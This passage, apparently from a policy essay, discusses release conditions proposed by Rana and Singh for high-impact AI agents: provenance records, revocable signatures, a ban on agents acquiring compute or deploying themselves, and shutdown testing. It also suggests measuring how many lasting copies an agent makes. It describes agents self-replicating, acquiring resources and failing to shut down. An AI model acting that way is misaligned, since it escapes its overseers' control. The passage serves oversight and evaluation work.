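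Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent for prompts, memories, tools, adapters and merges. As conditions for release, an agent could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, each version would need a signature its developer could revoke, and developers would have to test whether the agent still shut down on request in unfamiliar conditions.

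These conditions would be easiest to enforce on companies that run agents on their own servers. Revoking a signature does not stop someone from running downloaded weights on a private computer, and most models on Hugging Face don't name a parent. The proposed thresholds are also mostly prohibitions, with no figure for how much evolvability is too much. An estimate of R could provide that figure. Evaluators could measure how many lasting copies an agent makes in a closed network with realistic defences, and refuse release unless the average is well below 1. They would have to repeat the test whenever the agent gained new tools, since an agent that averages 0.2 copies with one set of tools might average more than 1 with another.
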